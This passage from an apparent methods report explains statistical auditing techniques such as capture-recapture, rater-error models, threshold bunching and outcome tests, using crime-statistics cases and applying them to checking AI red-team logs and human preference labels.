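The Connecticut comparison worked because the courts kept their records for their own purposes, and a trooper who invented a stop did not create a court case. A vendor's work log is a weaker check on its labels if the same software produces both, because an invented label may come with an invented work session. The developer's own server log would be a better check, because an auditor could use it to find labels for pairs of responses that the server never sent to a rater.

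Even a perfect match shows only that the work took place, because a rater who opens each comparison, waits a minute and clicks at random will also have a work session for every label.

### Asking victims and users

Record linkage can't find crimes that have no record, but a victim survey can estimate how many there are by scaling up the answers of a random sample. Suppose 10,000 people in a city of a million are interviewed and report 300 thefts. The estimate for the city is 30,000 thefts. If the police recorded 12,000, the dark figure, meaning the number of unrecorded thefts, is about 18,000.

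Interviewers can also ask whether the victim told the police, which helps explain the gap. If victims reported half of these thefts, the police learned of 15,000 and recorded 12,000. The police records therefore omit 15,000 thefts that nobody reported and 3,000 that the police learned of but did not record. Inspectors who checked a sample of police files could find only thefts from the second group.

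Crime surveys leave some crimes uncounted too. In a January 1971 test in San Jose, California, interviewers visited people whom police files listed as recent victims. These people mentioned about 90% of the burglaries but only about half of the assaults. Surveys also miss offences such as drug dealing, where nobody involved sees themselves as a victim.

A developer could survey a random sample of a chatbot's users about harmful or wrong answers, preferably soon after a conversation. The survey would pick up failures that testers never looked for. In the earlier example, testers logged 18 times as many failures for hate speech as for medical advice, although the model performed equally badly on both. Reports from users who had followed bad medical advice might show that the log was misleading.

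A survey of users would miss some failures. Many users would not recognise a wrong dose any more than the testers did. A user who asked for instructions for a weapon and got them would have no reason to complain, and someone the chatbot defamed might not be a user at all. A survey also measures how often failures happen in ordinary use, while a red-team log records what a determined person can make the model do, so both may be right even if they differ.

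### Estimating how many failures nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two red teams test the same model. Team A finds 40 distinct failures and team B finds 30, with 12 in common, so together they have found 58. Team B found 12 of team A's 40 failures, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the failures that exist, its 30 failures imply a total of 100:

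estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

This simple formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use Chapman's version:

(40 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (12 + 1) - 1 = 97.

About 39 failures would then remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough, with a 95% margin of error of about 32 either way.

According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used this method on faults in program designs since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's findings as one catch. Eick and colleagues could not check the estimates from their 13 review sessions against the true number of faults, because nobody knew it.

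The method assumes that finding a failure doesn't make one team more or less likely to have found it than the other. A shared checklist breaks this assumption. Suppose a model has 100 failures, of which 40 are on a checklist that both teams use:

| | On the checklist | Not on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that exist | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by team A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by team B | 24 | 6 | 30 |
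| Expected overlap | 18 | 1 | 19 |

With 19 failures found by both teams, the estimate is now 40 × 30 / 19, or about 63, although 100 failures exist. The teams look in the same places, which increases the overlap and so lowers the estimate. Teams with separate checklists would still overlap too much if some failures are easier to find than others. If the developer instead tells the teams to divide the work, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

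An analyst also has to decide whether two entries describe the same failure. If the teams word their findings differently and the analyst recognises only 8 of the 12 matches, the simple estimate rises from 100 to 150. False entries also raise the estimate. Suppose one list contains all 100 real failures and the other has 40 entries, of which only 30 are real. The formula gives 100 × 40 / 30, or about 133. False entries are a serious problem for red-team logs. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reported many successes, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

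The developer must also keep duplicate findings. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method needs the number of faults each inspector found alone and the number both found. If the developer rewards or keeps only unique failures, the log may not show the overlap.

Both teams also need to find something. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies Chapman's formula to a case in which one reviewer found 12 defects in a piece of AI-assisted work and another found none. The formula estimates a total of 12, which would mean the first reviewer found everything. It would give the same estimate if the work contained 500 defects, because a reviewer who finds nothing provides no information about what the other one missed.

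### Capture-recapture on AI systems

Capture-recapture has rarely been used on AI failures so far. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites one study that estimates how complete a security audit of a language model is, treating each of several audit approaches as a catch. Another used AI judges to count wrong labels. Its margins of error were reliable, but too wide to make it more useful than a simple count of the errors the judges had found.

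Theodoro's own experiments count actions rather than failures. An AI agent may delete a file or send an email without any log recording it, which matters to anyone investigating what a model did during a test. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shut down and restarted the relays that carried log messages. Theodoro then estimated the number of actions from the overlap between these messages and a record of the system's state after the sessions, such as which files had changed.

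In the main test, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate is 89.7%, just short of the 90% target.

Without the record of the system's final state, the interval based on the two message logs contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The experiment shut down both relays at the same time, so the logs tended to lose the same actions, much as two teams using the same checklist overlook the same failures.

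Theodoro also simulated losses in otherwise complete logs. In one set of tasks, software matched log entries by what the action did instead of by an exact ID, and the interval contained the true number only 40% of the time, compared with 95% when exact IDs were used. In another test, logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider, so a user would have had no warning.

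For this reason, Theodoro recommends checking how the logs work before trusting an estimate. A developer with two red teams could check whether the teams had shared prompts, tools or tips. It could also give every response an identification number when the model produces it, so that people could tell which response an entry refers to. They would still have to decide whether two responses show the same failure.

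### Estimating raters' errors without the right answers

Several raters' labels for the same items can show how accurate each rater is, even if nobody knows the correct labels. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the best-known method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to measure errors in patient records, and tried the method on five anaesthetists' judgements of whether 45 patients were fit for a general anaesthetic. It works in four steps:

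1. Guess the right answer for each item, for example by taking the majority.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each rater gives each wrong answer.
3. Work out how likely each possible answer is for each item, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the right answer is k is proportional to

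share of items whose answer is k × the product, over all raters, of P(the rater's label, if the answer is k).

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three raters choose between two responses, each is equally accurate whichever response is right, and their mistakes are independent. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. If raters i and j are right with probability a and b, then

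2 × agreement - 1 = (2a - 1) × (2b - 1).

The three agreement rates give three equations with three unknowns. If the raters do better than chance, the only solution is that they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. A developer could use these accuracies to give rater 1's votes more weight, without paying an expert to check any votes.

The assumption that the mistakes are independent is easy to break. Suppose the guidelines tell all three raters to prefer a response that is actually worse in 20% of comparisons. The raters follow the guidelines as accurately as before, so they agree as often as before and the model's estimates stay the same:

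| Rater | Accuracy the model estimates | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 70% | 62% |

The model has measured how well the raters follow the guidelines. This may be exactly what the developer needs if it wrote the guidelines carefully and wants the raters to stand in for its own judgement. But the measurement doesn't help the developer find out whether the guidelines are wrong.

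Errors that only some raters share can be worse. Suppose rater 1 works honestly and is right 90% of the time, while raters 2 and 3 copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. Raters 2 and 3 always agree with each other, and each agrees with rater 1 on 66% of comparisons. The equations give an accuracy of 100% for the copiers and only 66% for rater 1, so a vendor that relied on these figures might dismiss the only honest rater.

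The method also assumes that each item has one right answer. That suits an arithmetic question, but if raters are giving their own views on a joke, it will score those with minority tastes as inaccurate. The method also requires an auditor to know which labels came from the same rater, and the published HelpSteer3 rows don't show this.

Expert-checked answers to a random sample of items would help expose errors that all the raters share, as long as the experts don't simply apply the same guidelines. The model therefore supplements sample inspections rather than replacing them.

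### Combining police counts with surveys

Criminologists use a related approach to measure error in crime statistics. Ian Brunton-Smith, Jose Pina-Sánchez and others have developed models that treat the true crime rate as unknown and both police figures and survey answers as imperfect measures of it. A simple model for an area starts with

police count = true number of crimes × share that the police record.

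Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a recording rate that is the same everywhere shifts every area's figure by the same amount. Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models Using Police Recorded Crime Rates*, showed that this can reduce or remove the bias in many analyses. Taking logarithms can't correct for a recording rate that rises or falls with whatever the researcher is studying, such as an area's income.

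A survey can help estimate how much the recording rate varies. If errors in the police records and the survey are unrelated, the variation the two sources share reflects real differences in crime. Suppose the logarithms of police counts have a variance (a measure of how much they differ between areas) of 0.25, those of survey estimates have a variance of 0.40, and their covariance (the variation they share) is 0.20. Real differences then account for 80% of the variation in the police figures (0.20 / 0.25) and 50% of the variation in the survey estimates (0.20 / 0.40).

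As with Dawid and Skene's method, shared errors make both sources look more accurate than they are. In areas where people distrust officials, victims may be less willing to talk to either the police or an interviewer. Both sources would then undercount crime in the same places, and the model would treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

A developer could apply the same calculation to the failure rates that red teamers and users report for each subject. This would work only if the two groups overlook different failures. If neither testers nor users can recognise a wrong dose, both groups will report few failures in medical advice, and the calculation will make that advice appear safe.

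## Statistical signs of uneven or manipulated judgement

Some statistical tests need little more than the records themselves, so an auditor can use them without a second source for comparison or time to judge a sample again. These tests work because honest figures rarely cluster on the favourable side of a threshold, and because people who judge similar cases should reach similar results on average.

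### Thefts just under $50

Around 1970, the FBI's index of serious crime counted a theft only if the stolen property was worth at least $50. Police officers had to estimate the value of stolen property they usually couldn't see, and an officer who wrote $49 instead of $50 kept the theft out of the index. Washington's figures mattered politically because Richard Nixon had proposed making the city a model of law enforcement. Jerry Wilson, who became its police chief in August 1969, reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime.

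Patrick Collins, a newspaper reporter, found thefts that the police had valued at roughly $49, although in some cases insurers had paid the victims several hundred dollars more. The police replied that such valuations are difficult and had always contained errors. Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, thought the key question was whether undervaluation had increased, which Collins's examples could not show.

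Seidman and Couzens compared monthly counts of thefts of $50 or more with counts of smaller thefts. Thieves' habits change little from month to month, so the two counts should rise and fall together. In the two years before Wilson took over, each additional theft of $50 or more went with about 1.2 additional smaller ones, and the larger thefts accounted for 81% of the variation in the smaller ones. In the two years afterwards, these figures fell to 0.3 and 9%. A formal test for a break in the relationship was highly significant, although they acknowledged that each month's figures depended partly on the previous month's, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

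The police then offered another explanation. Stations had listed many thefts of $5 or less in separate complaint books, and Wilson had ended this practice in November 1969, which would have added small thefts to the central records. Seidman and Couzens removed thefts of less than $5 from the figures and found almost the same pattern.

An accounting firm later sampled thefts that the police had valued at between $35 and $65, and corrected the valuations it thought were wrong:

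| Year to June | Police valued below $50 | Below $50 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 41% | 32% |
| 1971 | 54% | 48% |
| 1972 | 64% | 43% |

The auditors found 74 errors, of which 64 made the theft look less serious and 9 made it look more serious. Honest mistakes should be more evenly divided. But the auditors had better information for 1972, when officers began recording the victim's own valuation, so the corrected figures for that year are more reliable than those for earlier years. The audit also covered almost none of the period before Wilson's appointment, so it can't show that he changed anything.

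### Speeding tickets just below a higher fine

In Florida, the fine for driving 10 mph over the limit is about $75 higher than the fine for 9. Officers often know a driver's speed from radar but can write a lower one on the ticket. EconoFact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), a summary by the researchers who studied these tickets, reports that over 30% were for 9 mph over the limit and less than 1% were for 8 or 10. Drivers' actual speeds are very unlikely to explain this pattern.

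White drivers got 34% of their tickets at 9 mph over the limit, and minority drivers got 25%. This gap could reflect discrimination, or minority drivers might have been going faster. The tickets don't record the true speed, so Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, used as a benchmark the roughly one-third of officers who almost never reduced the speed they wrote down. If these officers stop the same kinds of drivers as their colleagues, their tickets show how fast their colleagues' drivers were going too.

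An earlier version of the paper, Goncalves and Mello (2018), gives the details for 1,142,628 tickets by 1,591 officers. On the strict officers' tickets, minority drivers were 1.5 mph faster than white drivers, but only 0.4 mph faster after controlling for the county and the driver's characteristics. The researchers then calculated, for each of the other officers,

discrimination = this officer's white-minority gap at 9 mph over - the strict officers' gap.

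Suppose an officer writes 50% of white drivers' tickets and 40% of minority drivers' tickets at 9 mph over the limit, while the strict officers write 1% of each group's tickets at that speed. The calculation, which also adjusts for the time and place of the stop, then gives a difference of 10 percentage points. In the published version, Goncalves and Mello estimate that 42% of officers discriminated.

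Not every cluster in these data is suspicious. At higher speeds, tickets also clustered at multiples of five, probably because officers without a radar gun were estimating. These clusters disappeared on tickets where the officer had recorded using a radar gun.

### Hospital waits just under four hours

Records can also cluster just before a time limit. English hospitals have to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within four hours, and during the period studied they could be fined for missing the target. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined records of 24.7 million visits and found a large spike in visits ending just before four hours. Data from a large American hospital had no such spike.

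The researchers measured the effect by fitting a smooth curve to waits under 3 hours or over 6 hours 40 minutes, and used it to estimate how the waits in between would have been distributed without the target. The number of extra patients just before four hours should match the number missing afterwards.

Staff could have produced the spike by recording false times, but several checks suggest that they mostly didn't. If staff record times honestly, each final digit from 0 to 9 should be about equally common, and Gruber and colleagues estimated from the digits that fewer than 1% of records were wrong. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and paid fines that they could have avoided by altering a few more records. The spike is therefore evidence that the target changed what hospitals did. The researchers estimate that the target cut waits by 21 minutes for affected patients and reduced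 their deaths within 30 days by 14%. It also led doctors to admit some patients to a ward apparently just to end their recorded wait.

The same digit test gave a more worrying result in New Zealand, where the target was six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals. Lines (2020), in *Games People Play*, explains that about 10% of stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes should be exactly 360. After the target was introduced, the figure ranged from 11% to 38%. At 38%, about 31 of every 100 stays in that range are exactly six hours beyond the number the other nine minutes would predict. Rounding could explain some of these, but the preference for 360 appeared only after the target was introduced.

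### Cut-offs and minimum times for raters

A vendor can create a similar incentive by paying testers a bonus for each attempt that scores at least 50 on a 100-point harm scale. If the testers score their own attempts, the auditor should compare the number of scores just below 50 with the number at or just above it. Suppose that a similar project without a bonus has 120 scores from 45 to 49 and 110 from 50 to 54. If the project with the bonus has 60 and 170 in those ranges, testers probably raised about 60 scores to reach the threshold. The auditor needs the comparison project because people may choose 50 even without a bonus, since it is a round number in the middle of the scale.

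This doesn't work on the five-point scale of Anthropic's 2022 red-team log, because a large number of 3s may only mean that 3 is a common score. An auditor could instead look for a break in the data when the rule changed, as Seidman and Couzens did. Filtering can also remove the evidence. HelpSteer3-Preference's two-point filter, for example, prevents anyone from checking the published data for an unusual number of comparisons just inside the limit.

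Labelling times are harder to interpret when the software sets a minimum. If it blocks submissions during the first 60 seconds, labels will cluster at 61 seconds because everyone who decided sooner has to wait. The cluster shows only that the rule made some raters wait. A better test of whether raters are reading the responses is whether they take longer over longer ones. A rater who spends 61 seconds on a pair of responses totalling 250 words, and the same on a pair totalling 1,000, probably isn't reading the longer pair, though a glance may be enough if one response is gibberish. Repeating some comparisons without telling raters would help show whether the fast labels are less consistent.

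Labels can also cluster just before the time limit. Raters may have run out of time, or hourly workers may have finished early and left the timer running.

### Comparing raters who judge random items

When a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge should get a similar mix of defendants. If one judge jails 60% of several hundred defendants and another jails 40%, the difference comes mainly from the judges. In judge-leniency studies, researchers use this logic to measure how much judges differ without knowing the right decision in any case.

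The same comparison works for harm labels. Suppose 50 raters each judge 200 items drawn at random from one pool, and on average mark 20% of them harmful. Even raters with identical standards would differ a little, because some would happen to draw more harmful items. The standard deviation from chance alone would be

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

If the raters' actual rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the part that chance doesn't explain is

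√(8² - 2.8²) = 7.5 points.

If these underlying rates follow a bell curve, about a third of raters would mark fewer than 12.5% or more than 27.5% of items harmful in the long run. With only 20 items per rater, however, an observed spread of 8 points would be no evidence that the raters differed, because chance alone would give a spread of 8.9 points.

Goncalves and Mello made a similar check on the officers they studied. The officers' discrimination figures had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, while the chance error in each figure averaged 1.4 points, so most of the variation reflected real differences between officers.

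Rater severity largely cancels out in preference labels, because a harsh rater marks down both responses. An auditor could instead compare how often each rater chooses the longer response, the first response, or "neither response is valid".

The method fails if raters choose their own tasks. For example, two equally strict raters might draw from two queues, one with 30% harmful items and the other with 10%. The rater who takes three-quarters of their items from the first queue will mark 25% harmful, and the one who takes three-quarters from the second will mark 15%. An auditor would see a 10-point gap even though the raters agree completely. Skipping items has the same effect, as does sending the hardest ones to specialists. For the same reason, HelpSteer3-Preference's two vendors can't be compared fairly.

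Florida's officers also didn't encounter drivers at random. Across the state, a driver's characteristics helped predict whether the officer was lenient, partly because Hispanic drivers tended to get tickets in places where officers were strict with everyone. When Goncalves and Mello compared stops at similar times and places, most of this relationship disappeared. They still found a small link in one check, which they attribute to not knowing officers' exact patrol areas. A vendor could solve this problem more easily by letting raters choose most of their work, assigning a tenth of it at random, and using only that tenth to compare them.

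### Models of rater severity

Examiners have long had to compare markers who grade different candidates. One standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the severity of each marker together with the quality of the work. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it for hate speech, in a dataset where 11,143 people answered ten questions about some of 50,070 comments. For two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is

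log(P(higher answer) / P(lower answer)) = hatefulness of the comment - difficulty of the question - severity of the rater - threshold for the higher answer.

In this version, a rater with high severity is less likely to call a comment hateful. If a comment scores 1 and the question's difficulty and threshold are both 0, a rater with a severity of 0 will give the higher of two answers 73% of the time. This falls to 50% for a rater with a severity of 1 and 27% for a rater with a severity of 2. A reward model would give the same probabilities for equivalent gaps between two scores.

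Raters can judge different items as long as enough of those items overlap to connect the raters. In this dataset, 70 reference comments each received more than 200 sets of answers, so they can link many raters who otherwise saw different comments.

The model can also reveal faults that agreement checks miss. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models answer the same questions. Their agreement on the question about violence was high, at 0.76, where 1 is perfect. But the thresholds were out of order, which means a stronger answer did not consistently require a more hateful comment. The dataset's creators had found a similar fault in people's answers about genocide, and reduced that question's five options to two.

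*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies a severity model to OpenAI's human ratings of summaries. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also fits such models to ratings of summaries, separately for human and AI raters. It is unclear whether anyone has used clustering, timing or outcome tests to audit preference labels.

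A single severity figure may be too simple. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), it may be unrealistic to assume that a rater is equally severe towards every subject. A rater who is strict about slurs and relaxed about violence could look average overall. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that severity can also drift over time, so a vendor would need to keep estimating it.

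A harsh rater isn't necessarily a bad one either. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts people who label racist texts into groups with a shared perspective, and gives each group its own scale of how serious the racism is. In Coyne's terms, correcting for severity makes sense if raters stand in for the developer, but if they are casting votes, it changes their votes. If the labels are evidence of public opinion, the correction can stop an item's score from depending on which three people rated it, but the group's average severity still has to match the public's.

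### Outcome tests

Differences in severity can't show whether raters hold one group to a stricter standard than another. The economist Gary Becker proposed looking instead at how decisions turn out. If a bank lends to minority applicants only when they are exceptionally safe, the minority borrowers should repay more often than white ones. If police searches of minority drivers find drugs or weapons less often, officers may be searching those drivers on weaker suspicion. This test avoids the main weakness of comparing how often each group is searched, which is that the auditor would need to know everything the officer saw.

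Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain the main objection to outcome tests, called the problem of infra-marginality, with an example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell the types apart and search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers, although they apply the same rule to both. The test measures the average result of all searches, while bias concerns how suspicious a driver must be before an officer will search them.

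Simoiu and colleagues propose a "threshold test" to estimate the level of suspicion at which officers search each group. Search rates and success rates alone can't determine these thresholds. In one of their examples, officers search 71% of red drivers with 39% success and 64% of blue drivers with 44% success. These figures fit a threshold of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which is biased against red drivers. If suspicion is spread differently among the drivers, the same figures fit thresholds of 30% and 25%, which is biased against blue drivers. The test therefore uses differences between police departments, and depends on assumptions about how suspicion, which nobody recorded, varies within and between groups. In 4.5 million stops in North Carolina, they found that the ordinary outcome test could give misleading results in practice.

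For a harm label, the outcome could be the verdict of a specialist who hasn't seen the label, the result of a test of whether dangerous instructions would work, or a successful appeal by a user whose request the chatbot refused. Preference labels on questions of taste have no such outcome.

Suppose specialists confirm 80% of the responses that raters flagged as harmful in English and 60% of those flagged in Hindi. Raters may need less evidence of harm to flag a Hindi response, or the harmful English responses may be more blatant. A developer can investigate this more directly than police can with car searches. If raters score harm from 0 to 100 and flag anything scoring at least 50, specialists can review only the responses scored between 50 and 55. If they confirm about half of these in both languages, raters are probably applying a similar standard to both. Specialists can also review responses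 that just missed the cut-off, whereas police never learn what was in the cars they didn't search.

Comparing the acceptance rates from Singapore's 2024 red-team challenge resembles an outcome test. By Becker's reasoning, the lower rate for English would mean that testers flagged English responses more readily. But different people graded the English and non-English responses, so the difference could also come from the graders.

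### False alarms and raters who adapt

The Connecticut audit flagged many troopers whom the police later cleared, and tests on raters will also flag honest people. If a vendor runs five independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, about 23% of honest raters will fail at least one. If it runs only one test at the same level, and 50 of its 1,000 raters cheat, a test that catches 80% of cheaters will flag 40 of them and about 48 honest raters. If the vendor dismissed everyone it flagged, more than half of those dismissed would be honest.

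Seidman and Couzens looked at 29 cities besides Washington and saw a similar pattern in six. They inspected most of these cities only casually, so it is hard to know how many of the six patterns would have appeared by chance.

A common remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of raters. For the 50 raters in the earlier example, this means flagging only those at least 9.3 points from the average. But this would still flag about 12 of them, because the test looks for any difference from the average, and raters' standards normally differ somewhat. To find unusual raters, the vendor should compare each one with the 8-point spread of the whole group.

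The most extreme results also tend to be partly luck. Goncalves and Mello calculated each officer's discrimination from the officer's first 100 tickets. Officers in the worst 2% on this early measure ranked, on average, at around the worst 8% on a measure that used all their tickets. The early measure was useful but exaggerated how unusual these officers were. A vendor can reduce this problem by using half of a rater's labels to find suspicious patterns and the other half to check them.

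Raters may also learn to avoid detection. An officer who knows that auditors look for thefts recorded at $49 can write $38 instead, and a rater can wait before clicking so as not to seem too fast. In the earlier example, a rater who marks a random 20% of items harmful will have exactly average severity. The Rasch model can help catch this rater, because they will flag harmless items as often as harmful ones.

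Keeping the tests secret makes them harder to beat but prevents raters from challenging mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a compromise used by examination bodies, which publish the framework of a test and the evidence for its validity, but not the live questions or the answer key. Similarly, a vendor could tell raters that it checks their timing and severity, and give them a right of appeal, without revealing which items it uses or where the cut-offs are.

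Removing a threshold could also remove the reason to cheat. In 1973 the FBI began counting thefts of any value in its index, so officers could no longer keep a theft out by valuing it at $49. But auditors also lost the test that had exposed the practice. A vendor that replaced its bonus at 50 points with hourly pay would likewise remove the reason to cheat and lose a way to detect it.
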